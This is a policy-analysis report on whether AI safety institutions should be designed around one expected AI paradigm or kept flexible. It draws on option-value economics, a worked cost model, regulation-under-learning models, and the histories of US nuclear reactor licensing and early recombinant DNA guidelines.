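# When to Commit AI Safety Institutions to One Expected Kind of AI

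## The choice between committing now and waiting

AI safety institutions are the research groups, government testing institutes, laws and lasting company policies meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. The founders of such an institution have to decide what kind of AI it is for. They can design it closely around the AI they expect, with specialist staff and rules that name particular technical features. They can make it more general, which will usually make it less effective against any one danger but easier to adapt. Or they can wait to set it up until it is clearer how the technology will develop.

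This expectation has two parts, a paradigm and a threat model. A paradigm is a dominant way of building AI, along with the expectations it creates about what AI can do and how it can fail. A threat model is a specific account of how an AI system could cause serious harm, for example by helping an amateur make a pathogen. One can change without the other. If developers changed how they build AI, the pathogen threat could remain while the tests and controls that guarded against it under the old paradigm stopped working.

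Some of what founders spend is a sunk cost, which means they cannot recover it if plans change. For example, they can recover most of the cost of an office lease, since another tenant can take it over, but not the cost of training inspectors for two years to run one kind of test. A stranded investment has lost most of its value because it was built for conditions that no longer hold. Lock-in means that changing an institution's design costs much more than keeping it. These problems can occur separately, since a stranded institution may be easy to close and a locked-in one may still do useful work.

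Staff skills, legal definitions, public promises and budgets can all lock in, for different reasons. Staff skills lock in because people hire others who share their training and judge new problems by the methods they know. Legal definitions lock in because amending a statute requires a new majority. A legislature might define the models a law covers by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. If ability then comes to depend more on inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while answering or acting, the law will cover the wrong models until it is amended. Public promises lock in because changing them can damage a company's reputation. Many company policies are if-then commitments, promises to apply a given safeguard if a model reaches a given level of ability, called a capability threshold. A company that rewrites such a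 promise for sound technical reasons can look much like one that is backing out. Budgets are easier to change, though a grant earmarked for one research programme creates jobs, and the people in those jobs will argue for renewal.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the basic case for waiting in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, working independently that year, studied decisions such as whether to develop land when development can't be undone and nobody yet knows what the land would be worth untouched. They found that a planner who expects to learn more should be slower to develop than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would suggest.

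Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to two periods. The planner can develop or preserve now, and the true benefits become known at the start of the second period. Developing now fixes the outcome for both periods, while preserving now lets the planner choose again once the benefits are known. If the planner preserves, the second period is worth the expected value of the better outcome, E[max]. An analyst who ignores this learning will instead average the value of each outcome and pick the higher average, max[E]. E[max] is never smaller than max[E], and the difference is the option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open while information arrives.

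Suppose preservation is certain to be worth 5, while development is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Both are worth 5 on average, so comparing averages gives no reason to prefer either. A planner who waits to learn what development is worth can preserve in the bad case and develop in the good one, for an average of 7.5. The option value is therefore 2.5. Fisher insists that this result does not depend on risk aversion. A planner who cares only about averages would still give up as much as 2.5 to keep the choice open.

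Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached the same conclusion about business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In their example, a firm can build a factory at a sunk cost, and the price of its product will rise or fall next period and then stay constant. Under the standard rule, the firm builds if expected revenue exceeds the cost. But it can also wait a period, build only if the price rises, and avoid the loss if it falls. Dixit and Pindyck compare the opportunity to build to a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building today uses up that right. Fisher shows that their option value has exactly the form E[max] − max[E], so the factory decision has the same structure as the wilderness decision.

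Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, held that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the value of the information it would gain by waiting. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, thought that firms often face this choice, because most investment spending is largely sunk and most of it can be delayed.

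The extra benefit needed to justify committing now rather than waiting can be large. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, modelled a policy to cut a pollutant whose future harm is uncertain and keeps changing. With his central values for that uncertainty, the expected benefits had to be more than twice the cost to justify adopting the policy, whereas under the ordinary cost-benefit rule they would only have to exceed the cost.

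The OECD lists three conditions for an option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn. For AI, the third is the most open to doubt. A government gains from postponing a rule only if relevant facts emerge in the meantime and it has people able to recognise them. The case for waiting also depends on people's preferences. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

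### Two irreversibilities

The discussion so far has treated only the investment as irreversible, but in most questions of public safety the harm is irreversible too. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) focuses on this problem. A policy against pollution imposes sunk costs, such as filters on power stations, which favour waiting. But pollution that stays in the air or kills off a species is also permanent, so preventing it brings what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit", which favours acting at once. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation leaves out both effects. Omitting the first overstates the case for acting now, omitting the second understates it, and the theory doesn't determine which error is larger.

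A small difference can decide whether it is better to act now or wait, as an example in Pindyck's 2001 paper shows. A policy costs $2 billion and would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years that figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and stay there. The ordinary calculation favours adopting the policy today, by $0.5 billion. But it is better to wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the damage proves high. Waiting saves $1.330 billion and causes extra pollution that costs $1.243 billion, which leaves it ahead by $0.087 billion.

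Pindyck then changed one assumption at a time. If 1% of the pollutant disappears each year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better by $0.162 billion. Widening the range of future damage to between $0 and $40, with the same average, raises the advantage of waiting to $0.506 billion. Finally, he let society cancel the policy after ten years and recover part of its cost. If 90% is recoverable, acting now is better by $0.098 billion. If less than 62.5% is recoverable, society would never cancel, so the option to do so doesn't affect the decision. This last result matters most for anyone designing an institution, because founders have some control over how much of its cost they can recover but very little over how long the damage lasts.

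More surprisingly, the value of waiting in the model comes only from the low-damage outcome. If the damage proves high, society would have wanted the policy anyway. It would regret the policy only if it had spent $2 billion on a problem that turned out to be small. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) also describes the opposite case. When the harm is long-lived and the safeguards are easy to remove, the regret comes from bad news, because a regulator can relax a limit that proves too strict but cannot undo the harm that has already accumulated.

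Climate policy is the field in which economists have tried hardest to find out which effect is stronger. In Pindyck's review of that work, studies without a possible catastrophe mostly found that the sunk cost of policy matters more and that governments should go slowly. Studies with a catastrophe could reach the opposite conclusion, but only if the chance of catastrophe rose steeply with the amount of pollution. When that chance was constant whatever the policy, in one model the best policy was even to pollute more in the meantime. The researchers had largely assumed their catastrophes rather than inferred them from evidence. Arguments about AI risk share that weakness, because almost any model will justify early action if it assumes a large irreversible harm and the action reduces the chance of that harm.

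### A worked example

The following example uses numbers invented for this report. It puts costs and averted harm on one scale and ignores discounting.

A government can build a safety structure for paradigm A now, at a cost of 4. There is a 0.6 chance that paradigm A lasts, in which case the structure later averts harm worth 10. If another paradigm replaces A, the structure averts nothing until somebody adapts it to the new one. The cost of adapting it, called the refit cost, is also 4, as much as building a new structure. Or the government can wait until it is clear which paradigm has won, and then build the right structure for a net gain of 10 − 4 = 6.

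Committing now costs 4. It has a 0.6 chance of bringing 10 and a 0.4 chance of bringing 6, which is 10 minus the refit cost of 4. Its expected value is therefore −4 + 6 + 2.4 = 4.4, plus the interim benefit (the harm the institution averts before the uncertainty clears). Waiting is worth 6 and has no interim benefit, so committing now is better only if the interim benefit exceeds 1.6.

That figure, 1.6, is the chance of a shift (0.4) times the refit cost (4). The price of the original structure does not affect it, because the government pays 4 for a structure whether it commits now or waits. Committing now costs more only if the government has to pay a second time. In the cases of the factory and Pindyck's pollution policy, by contrast, a decision-maker who waits may never spend the money. If there were also a 10% chance that no structure would be needed, the threshold would rise to 1.84.

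Three changes, made one at a time, add the considerations that people raise most often in real disputes. The first is blocking, where an old structure prevents its own replacement through vested interests, habit or law. If blocking has a 50% chance of defeating the refit, the value of committing falls to 3.2 and the bar rises to 2.8. The danger of a premature institution is then more that it will keep out the right one than that it will waste money.

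The window for building an institution can close if public attention fades or an industry grows strong enough to resist. If waiting carries a 30% chance of this, it is worth only 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, less than the 4.4 from committing now, even with no interim benefit. Reusability instead lowers the refit cost. If three quarters of the structure carries over to a new paradigm, the refit costs 1 and the interim benefit needed to justify committing falls to 0.4. Raising confidence in paradigm A from 60% to 90% would have the same effect, but is usually far harder than writing a flexible statute.

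| Case | Committing now, before any interim benefit | Waiting | Interim benefit needed to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4.4 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 50% chance of blocking | 3.2 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 30% chance that the window closes | 4.4 | 4.2 | none |
| Three quarters reusable | 5.6 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

The general rule is to commit when

d + w(B − I) > (1 − p)[S + b(B − S)]

where d is the interim benefit, w the chance of a closing window, B the later benefit, I the building cost, p the chance that the paradigm lasts, S the refit cost and b the chance of blocking. On the left stands what delay would lose: the harm averted in the meantime, and the net value of an institution that might never come to exist. On the right stands what haste would lose, which arises only if the paradigm shifts. The government then pays for the refit or, where blocking occurs, forfeits everything the refitted structure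 would have earned. Pindyck's two irreversibilities fall on opposite sides. Permanent damage during the delay raises d, and sunk institutional costs raise S.

The rule can also be used to value the general form. A design that cuts the refit cost from 4 to 1 has a 0.4 chance of saving 3, so it is worth up to 1.2 in higher building costs or weaker protection. It would be worth nothing extra to a founder who was sure of paradigm A, because they would expect no refit.

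The rule assumes that the closing window can shut out only those who waited, which is doubtful. A legislature too hostile to create a new agency may also refuse to amend the powers of an old one, even though an existing body has advantages such as staff, a budget line and a legal mandate. If the window again has a 30% chance of closing, and closing also stops refits, committing is worth only 3.68 against 4.2 for waiting. The government then does need an interim benefit, of more than 0.52, for committing to be the better choice. Anyone who argues from urgency therefore has to show both that the chance to act will pass and that what people build now can still be changed afterwards.

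### Learning by acting and learning by waiting

In the example, news about the paradigm arrives on a fixed date whatever the government does. Much of the argument over AI policy depends on whether that is realistic. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about the harms of AI simply as time passes. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines what happens in that model if society learns only by using AI.

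Gans considers a single planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Each unit of use brings a known benefit and may also bring a larger harm, to which the planner can only assign a probability. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm comes to light in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so the harm is certain to be found under full adoption and can't be found if no one uses AI. If no harm appears, the planner grows more confident that AI is safe, and the gain in confidence is larger when adoption has been wider.

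Suppose first that the planner can withdraw AI once harm appears. Adoption then buys information as well as the direct benefit, and it can be worth accepting an expected loss today in order to find out. To put illustrative numbers into Gans's payoff formula, let the benefit be 1, the possible harm 3 and next year's payoffs worth 90% of this year's. Without learning, the planner should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 33%. With learning by doing, full adoption pays up to about 49%. (The 2024 draft has a sign slip in the formula for this limit, which would put it much higher; the result that learning raises the limit stands either way.)

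If nobody can withdraw AI after adoption, people who learn about it by adopting it must live with whatever they find. An optimist, who would adopt at the present odds, then has a reason to hold back and see. A pessimist, who would not adopt at all at those odds, may have a reason to adopt a little. In the alternative, which Gans calls "lab learning," evidence comes from tests that don't require adoption, and this never speeds adoption up.

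| How the planner learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Faster adoption | Slower for an optimist; faster or unchanged for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist; unchanged for a pessimist |

Gans expects lab learning to work when the thing being tested behaves the same way in the world as in the lab, as many physical products do. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond, because lab tests can reveal direct effects but not how a whole society adjusts.

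These results concern the spread of AI and apply only partly to safety institutions. A new inspectorate will learn by doing which evidence companies can supply and which of its tests are worthless, but it will not learn which paradigm will win, because developers decide that. In the worked example, acting early in this way lowers the later cost of building or refitting but does not change when news about the paradigm arrives. A safety institution that waits while one paradigm dominates may also learn a lot about that paradigm but almost nothing about its successor. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) models two competing technologies in which the harms of each come to light only through its own use. If everyone adopts one, the planner's estimate of the other's danger never changes.

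*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning with a conflict of interest in one model. A firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and can never scale it back. It learns from scaling and from the passage of time, and the two can interact, as when a side effect appears only after wide use and several years. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares less than society about the harm, or gains more from success, so it tends to keep scaling when the regulator would rather stop. The regulator does not know what the firm might learn or exactly how the firm's interests differ, so it looks for the policy that does best in the worst case.

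The answer is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale the technology by each date. The regulator moves the cap as its own information changes, following the path it would choose if it controlled the technology directly. The firm faces no tax or penalty below the cap. The reasoning is that a firm with a taste for risk will stay below the cap only when it has a strong reason, such as bad news or the hope of useful news to come, and in those cases society also gains from its restraint. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the firm has seen. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee. For a finite set of technology levels, they also prove that this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow at every later point.

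Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier model, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), includes only learning by doing and leads to a similar design, in which firms experiment freely up to a hard quota that changes only as the regulator learns. The quota guards against a failure that can occur under a simple tax on development when harms are rare and extreme. Each year without harm makes a firm slightly more confident, which can lead it to keep developing until society's losses have no limit.

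A speed limit commits regulators to a procedure but leaves the level open, and to that extent it is a middle course between fitting an institution to one forecast and having none. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 model can include the value of buying time for institutions. In that version, a harmful technology can become safe at some rate as people develop laws and technical remedies, which come more slowly at larger scales, and speed limits remain the best policy. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume in their proofs that regulator and firm can observe a single measure of scale. A real cap needs a unit, and choosing one again means committing to an expected kind of AI, because the quantity that tracks danger under one paradigm may not track it under the next. They also leave open where the limits should lie, who should decide and how anyone would enforce them.

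Gibson and Tang, at the Harvard Kennedy School, recommend treating each AI regulation as an investment that comes with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. They also recommend leaning towards caution because the harm could be near-existential. Regulators can follow this advice only if they can notice when an option is worth using, which is one argument for building expertise before making rules.

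*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) gives conditions under which a pilot, the cheapest form of early action, is better than either committing now or waiting. It considers a company deciding whether to install AI while the technology improves. The company can deploy fully now, at a cost it can't recover, but it will then capture only a fraction of later improvements, depending on how modular its system is. It can wait to see how far the technology has come before deciding. Or it can run a pilot, which earns nothing immediately but leaves the company better able to use whatever technology arrives.

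A pilot is better than waiting if and only if the expected value of the capability it builds exceeds its cost. Greater uncertainty raises the value of both waiting and piloting, but doesn't change the value of immediate deployment, which depends only on the average. In one of Tewari's numerical cases, where a deployed system captures 20% of future improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deployment −0.098. If the system captures 80% instead, the value of deployment rises to 0.358, making it the best choice, while the other two values stay the same. Faster expected progress can therefore make AI more valuable but full deployment today less attractive, if today's system cannot absorb that progress.

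The numbers are illustrative, and Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI. The model also counts a company's profits but not harm to others, and it assumes modularity costs nothing. Its most useful point holds despite these limits. The value of a pilot depends on how much of what people learn from it still applies after the technology changes. A polished demonstration on one AI model's current interface may teach almost nothing that will still apply.

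The same holds for a small safety body in the worked example. With a 30% chance that the window closes, waiting is worth 4.2 and full commitment 4.4. A pilot that costs 1 and keeps the window open for a full institution is worth 6 − 1 = 5, so full commitment is worth more only if the interim benefit exceeds 0.6. If the pilot's lessons also cut the later building cost by 1 under any paradigm, the pilot is worth 6. If they help only under paradigm A, it is worth 5.6. But if politicians do not treat a small pilot as a foothold, the window can still close. The pilot is then worth 3.9, even if its lessons apply under every paradigm, and waiting is better.

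## US nuclear rules written for one type of reactor

American nuclear regulation shows how blocking, which the worked example assumed, happens in a real agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, inherited and extended a set of rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Developers who wanted to use gas, liquid sodium or molten salt as the coolant had to explain, rule by rule, why parts of the set should not apply to them. Congress ordered a general alternative in 2019, and it took effect in April 2026.

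### How water won

A reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from the fuel, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons enough to keep the chain reaction going. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Heavy-water reactors use water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and many gas-cooled reactors use graphite as the moderator. In the 1950s, engineers were working on all of these designs and several others. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate at the time.

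In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan (1990) explained why they did not. He started from a theory about competing technologies that improve with use. Each sale makes a technology cheaper or more reliable, so the next buyer is more likely to choose it, and a small early lead can grow until one technology has the whole market. A different technology might have served better if everyone had adopted it instead.

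Light-water reactors got their lead from the US Navy, which wanted submarines that could stay submerged without air for a diesel engine. Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor program, chose light water and developed it intensively. He also shaped the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which he proposed as a fallback when his plans for an aircraft-carrier reactor were in trouble. The navy could use what it learned there for a later carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. By the end of 1960, the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Its two main contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric, had by then built or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

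Those two firms then offered utilities a fixed price and bore any overrun themselves. General Electric promised that its Oyster Creek plant, announced in 1963, would produce electricity for 60% less than the AEC had quoted the year before. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. US subsidies for reactors in Europe covered only types tested in the United States, which helped the same two firms. Experience did lower costs. In one estimate that Cowan cites, completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second cut it by another 4%. But buyers were mostly counting on experience that nobody had yet. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. Europeans took the American orders as a sign that light water worked, and Americans drew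 the same conclusion when Europeans gave up their own gas-graphite designs.

Cowan also treats light water as inferior to its rivals, but the evidence for this is thinner. In a 1954 appraisal that he cites, a light-water design was the cheapest, at 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, and a sodium-graphite design was the most expensive, at 10.3. The appraiser warned that even this gap might fall within the margin of uncertainty. Cowan's later figures on how reliably reactors ran do not control for differences in regulation between countries. The argument about lock-in does not depend on light water being inferior. As in Gans's model of two technologies, people, including regulators, learned much more about the design in use than about the others.

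### Requirements that presuppose water

The main licensing rules are in Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An appendix added in 1971 contains the general design criteria, which state what a plant's safety systems must achieve. The NRC's *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Non-Light-Water Reactors* (2018) explains that these criteria are based on light-water technology. They are minimum requirements for water-cooled plants and only guidance for other types. A separate review for the NRC concluded that slightly more than half of the criteria could apply to other reactors and that the rest needed changing or replacing.

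So the law never prohibited other coolants, but detailed requirements that make sense only for some power reactors apply to all of them. In a draft paper, NRC staff (2021) reviewed these requirements one by one. One concerns pressurised thermal shock, in which cold water hits the hot steel of a reactor vessel under high pressure and can crack it. Every applicant must describe its protection against this by reference to rules that cover only light-water reactors. The staff knew of no other design that operated in conditions where it could happen, yet developers of other designs still needed an exemption. Applicants must also evaluate their emergency core cooling under a rule for light-water reactors, whose coolant can boil away rapidly if a pipe breaks. Molten salt and sodium reactors run at low pressure and do not lose coolant in that way.

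The phrase "reactor coolant pressure boundary" caused more work. In a light-water reactor, it refers to the vessel and pipes that hold the pressurised water and help contain radioactive material. Some other reactors have no such boundary, and in others it does little for safety because different barriers hold the radioactive material. But Part 50 uses the phrase to define which equipment counts as safety-related, and the staff listed nine other provisions that depend on that definition. A developer who asks for an exemption from the definition has to work out what changes in each of those provisions.

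To grant an exemption, the NRC must find that it is lawful, poses no undue risk to the public and is consistent with national security, and that at least one special circumstance applies. Where a requirement merely referred to a light-water rule, the staff offered to document the exemption themselves from information already in the application, but other requests needed long technical arguments. Working out which rules needed an exemption also took effort. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) wrote a report for its planned gas-cooled microreactor on which rules applied, which did not, which it could satisfy in some other way and which might require an exemption. Since an exemption belongs to one application, the next developer had to make its own case. Part of the refit cost therefore recurred with each new developer, whereas in the worked example it is incurred only once.

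A few rules show that drafters could have avoided some of this. Applicants have to meet the requirements that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island only where they are "technically relevant" to a design, so an applicant who can show that one is irrelevant needs no exemption. Similarly, under the rule on combustible gases, a short statement may be enough for a reactor without water if its design cannot produce such gases. Both rules are specific about the danger, but they also state when it arises.

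Detailed rules had large advantages for the reactors that were running. The NRC added requirements on fire protection, emergency planning and aircraft impact as operating experience and outside events exposed weaknesses, and it applied some of them to existing plants. Detailed engineering codes also save work, because a company that uses a recognised standard doesn't have to justify the quality of each component from scratch. For this reason, the NRC staff encouraged even developers of other reactors to use the light-water codes where they fitted.

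Early versions of the alternative designs were not obviously safer than light-water reactors. *Regulatory history of non-light-water reactors in the U.S.* (Samanta, Diamond and Horak, 2020) describes partial meltdowns at two reactors cooled by liquid metal, the experimental EBR-I in 1955 and Fermi-1 in 1966. The paper also describes how the AEC treated Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant, as a research and development reactor and required less of it than of light-water plants of the time. Later reviewers found gaps in areas such as fire protection and the documentation of calculations, some of which arose because the plant's licence had not required that information. The looser rules made the plant easier to license, but they also left the regulator with less knowledge to use in licensing the next one.

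The early choice looks defensible under the rule for committing, because the interim benefit was large and light water lasted for more than half a century.

### Forty years of refitting

The NRC knew about the mismatch. It published a policy on advanced reactors in 1986, and by 1993 its staff had documented where several new designs conflicted with existing requirements. In July 2013 it began working with the Department of Energy to adapt the general design criteria. The department proposed a version covering six types of reactor in December 2014. The NRC issued its guidance, which was not binding, in April 2018, almost five years after the work began.

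The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 required the NRC to write a technology-inclusive framework by the end of 2027, which became Part 53. The rulemaking took nearly six years and included dozens of public meetings, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. In the final rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), the NRC acknowledges that it had developed its existing requirements mainly for light-water reactors. The rule took effect on 29 April 2026, and Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) notes that the agency finished more than a year early.

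Part 53 relies more on analyzing the risks of a particular design and less on requiring particular equipment. Applicants who use it no longer need exemptions from the light-water provisions of Part 50, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). Part 53 is optional, and Part 50 remains in force, as does Part 52, a licensing process that dates from 1989. Keeping all three is untidy, but companies that have invested in the old requirements lose nothing, which removes one common motive for blocking new rules.

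The rules have kept changing since. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, as quoted in K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) describes as perhaps its most consequential in a generation. In September it proposed further changes to licensing and oversight, covered in Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. In October it issued a final rule that lets its reviewers draw on the Energy and War Departments' earlier authorisations of demonstration reactors. In November it concentrated the work of its independent safety committee on novel designs and significant safety issues, as described in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines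 Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Several of these changes are meant to speed up reviews whatever coolant a reactor uses, so if gas, sodium and salt reactors now get licences faster, it will be hard to tell how much of that is due to Part 53.

### How much the rules delayed other designs

The rules did not make light water reactors dominant. Utilities placed the decisive orders between 1962 and 1965, years before the general design criteria existed. Europeans also dropped their gas-graphite reactors, though they had their own regulators.

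Later failures also had causes other than licensing. The Clinch River project, a sodium-cooled reactor, had resolved every outstanding issue for its construction permit by January 1984, but it was already losing political support and never went ahead. Samanta and colleagues report that the NRC examined PRISM, another sodium-cooled design, from 1986 to 1994. Its staff found eight departures from light-water guidance, objected to only one and, after revisions, saw "no obvious impediments to licensing", but no utility built the reactor. The designers of a modular gas-cooled reactor found that a core small enough to cool itself in an accident would be too small to compete on price, so they had to change the core's shape. The Department of Energy stopped a successor project in 2011, before the licensing phase. The NRC paid for the longer report on which this history is based, so it had an interest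 in the result, but the cancellations are not in dispute.

Light-water reactors, which the rules were written for, also fared badly. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026) notes that only two reactors approved under the 1989 process have reached commercial operation. Both are water-cooled units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. If ill-fitting rules had been the main obstacle to new reactors, light-water designs should have done much better.

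These cases still understate the effect of the rules, because they include only projects that got far enough to leave a record. Investors who expected a long review with an uncertain outcome may never have funded other designs. Uncertainty about approval also raises the cost of borrowing, so regulation causes part of what looks like bad economics. PRISM, for example, received an encouraging assessment after eight years of review, but that is worth much less to a lender than a licence.

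Recent applications suggest that the old rules were an obstacle developers could overcome. Kairos Power applied in 2021 to build Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten salt, and received a construction permit in December 2023. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled power plant in Wyoming, and the NRC staff finished their safety review in December 2025. Both applied under Part 50. In January 2022 the NRC rejected Oklo's application for a small fast reactor because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. A technology-neutral rule would also have required much of that information.

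The expected savings from Part 53 are also modest. PolicyRisk's summary of the rule, *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* (2026), gives the NRC's estimate of net averted costs as $152 million or $203 million, depending on the discount rate, while a single large reactor costs billions. The estimate leaves out whatever society lost because some designs were never proposed, but it fits the other evidence that economics was probably the larger obstacle for most of the period and that the rules made a weak economic position worse.

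The NRC blocked other reactor designs, apparently unintentionally, by not having rules for them rather than by refusing them. It had little reason to write those rules while few developers applied, and the lack of rules gave developers less reason to apply. Expertise faded in the meantime, and by 2012 a team led by Sandia National Laboratories was recommending an organised effort to preserve what Americans had learned from running fast reactors before 1994. The delay may have reduced safety as well as costing money, since the NRC itself said that the modular gas-cooled reactor would heat up slowly in an accident and that its fuel could withstand about 1,600°C before releasing radioactive material.

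This also complicates the earlier conclusion that committing to light water was defensible. In the worked example, the chance that the paradigm lasts is a fact about the technology that the government can only estimate, but American regulators helped to determine that chance. Light water lasted partly because the rules, staff and engineering codes suited it, so its survival is weaker evidence of a good forecast than it first appears. Founders estimating how likely their expected paradigm is to last should therefore leave out anything their own institution would do to keep it in place.

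## Early rules on recombinant DNA and ozone that were built to be revised

The NRC took about forty years to get from its first policy on advanced reactors to general rules for them. Two other sets of early rules, also written with little evidence, changed within a few years. In 1974 biologists restricted experiments with recombinant DNA before anybody had shown that the work could hurt people, and regulators loosened the restrictions as the danger came to look smaller. In 1987 governments capped the chemicals they suspected of destroying the ozone layer, then lowered the caps when the threat came to look more serious. Both institutions adapted to what people learned, partly because of how their founders and successors designed them.

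### Interim rules for recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In a typical experiment of the 1970s, they cut open a plasmid (a small loop of DNA from a bacterium), spliced in a gene from another species and put the loop back into a bacterium, which copied the gene each time it divided. The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which commonly lives in the human gut.

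In July 1974 a committee of eleven scientists asked colleagues around the world to defer two types of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second linked DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee admitted in its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists everywhere observed the pause.

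About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), four or five voted against the final statement. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended more protection at first than later. It called its risk ratings "interim assignments", which scientists would have to revise up or down with experience. The day after the conference ended, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976, NIH issued its own guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

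The guidelines matched each kind of experiment with two kinds of containment, which Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3 and relied on bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory. EK1 used a standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12. For EK2, the draft guidelines required a weakened version in which the foreign DNA had less than a one in 100 million chance of surviving in nature. (Anthropic later modelled its AI Safety Levels on the related biosafety levels.)

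This arrangement made the rules easier to change. When regulators learned that one experiment was safer than they had thought, they could move it to a lower level without changing the levels themselves or the rules for other experiments. The NRC could not change the phrase "reactor coolant pressure boundary" in isolation, because so many other provisions depended on it. Much of the structure would also have stayed useful if recombinant DNA had turned out to be harmless. NIH had taken the physical levels from existing practice with dangerous microbes, and most universities already had a biosafety committee that dealt with other hazards.

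### Thirty months without a revision

The 1976 guidelines still nearly outlasted the reasons for them. They included a promise of frequent revision but no procedure for it. Donald Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, thought they clearly needed revising within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he describes them as "practically frozen" for the next two and a half years.

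Some of the corrections were needed because molecular biologists had written the rules without enough advice from specialists in infection, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. A workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought in such specialists in June 1977, and the participants agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Some of the evidence was older than the guidelines. *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* cites studies in which people and calves swallowed large doses of K-12 and the bacteria usually failed to settle in the gut. Waiting longer to write the rules would not have helped much here, but a wider committee might have.

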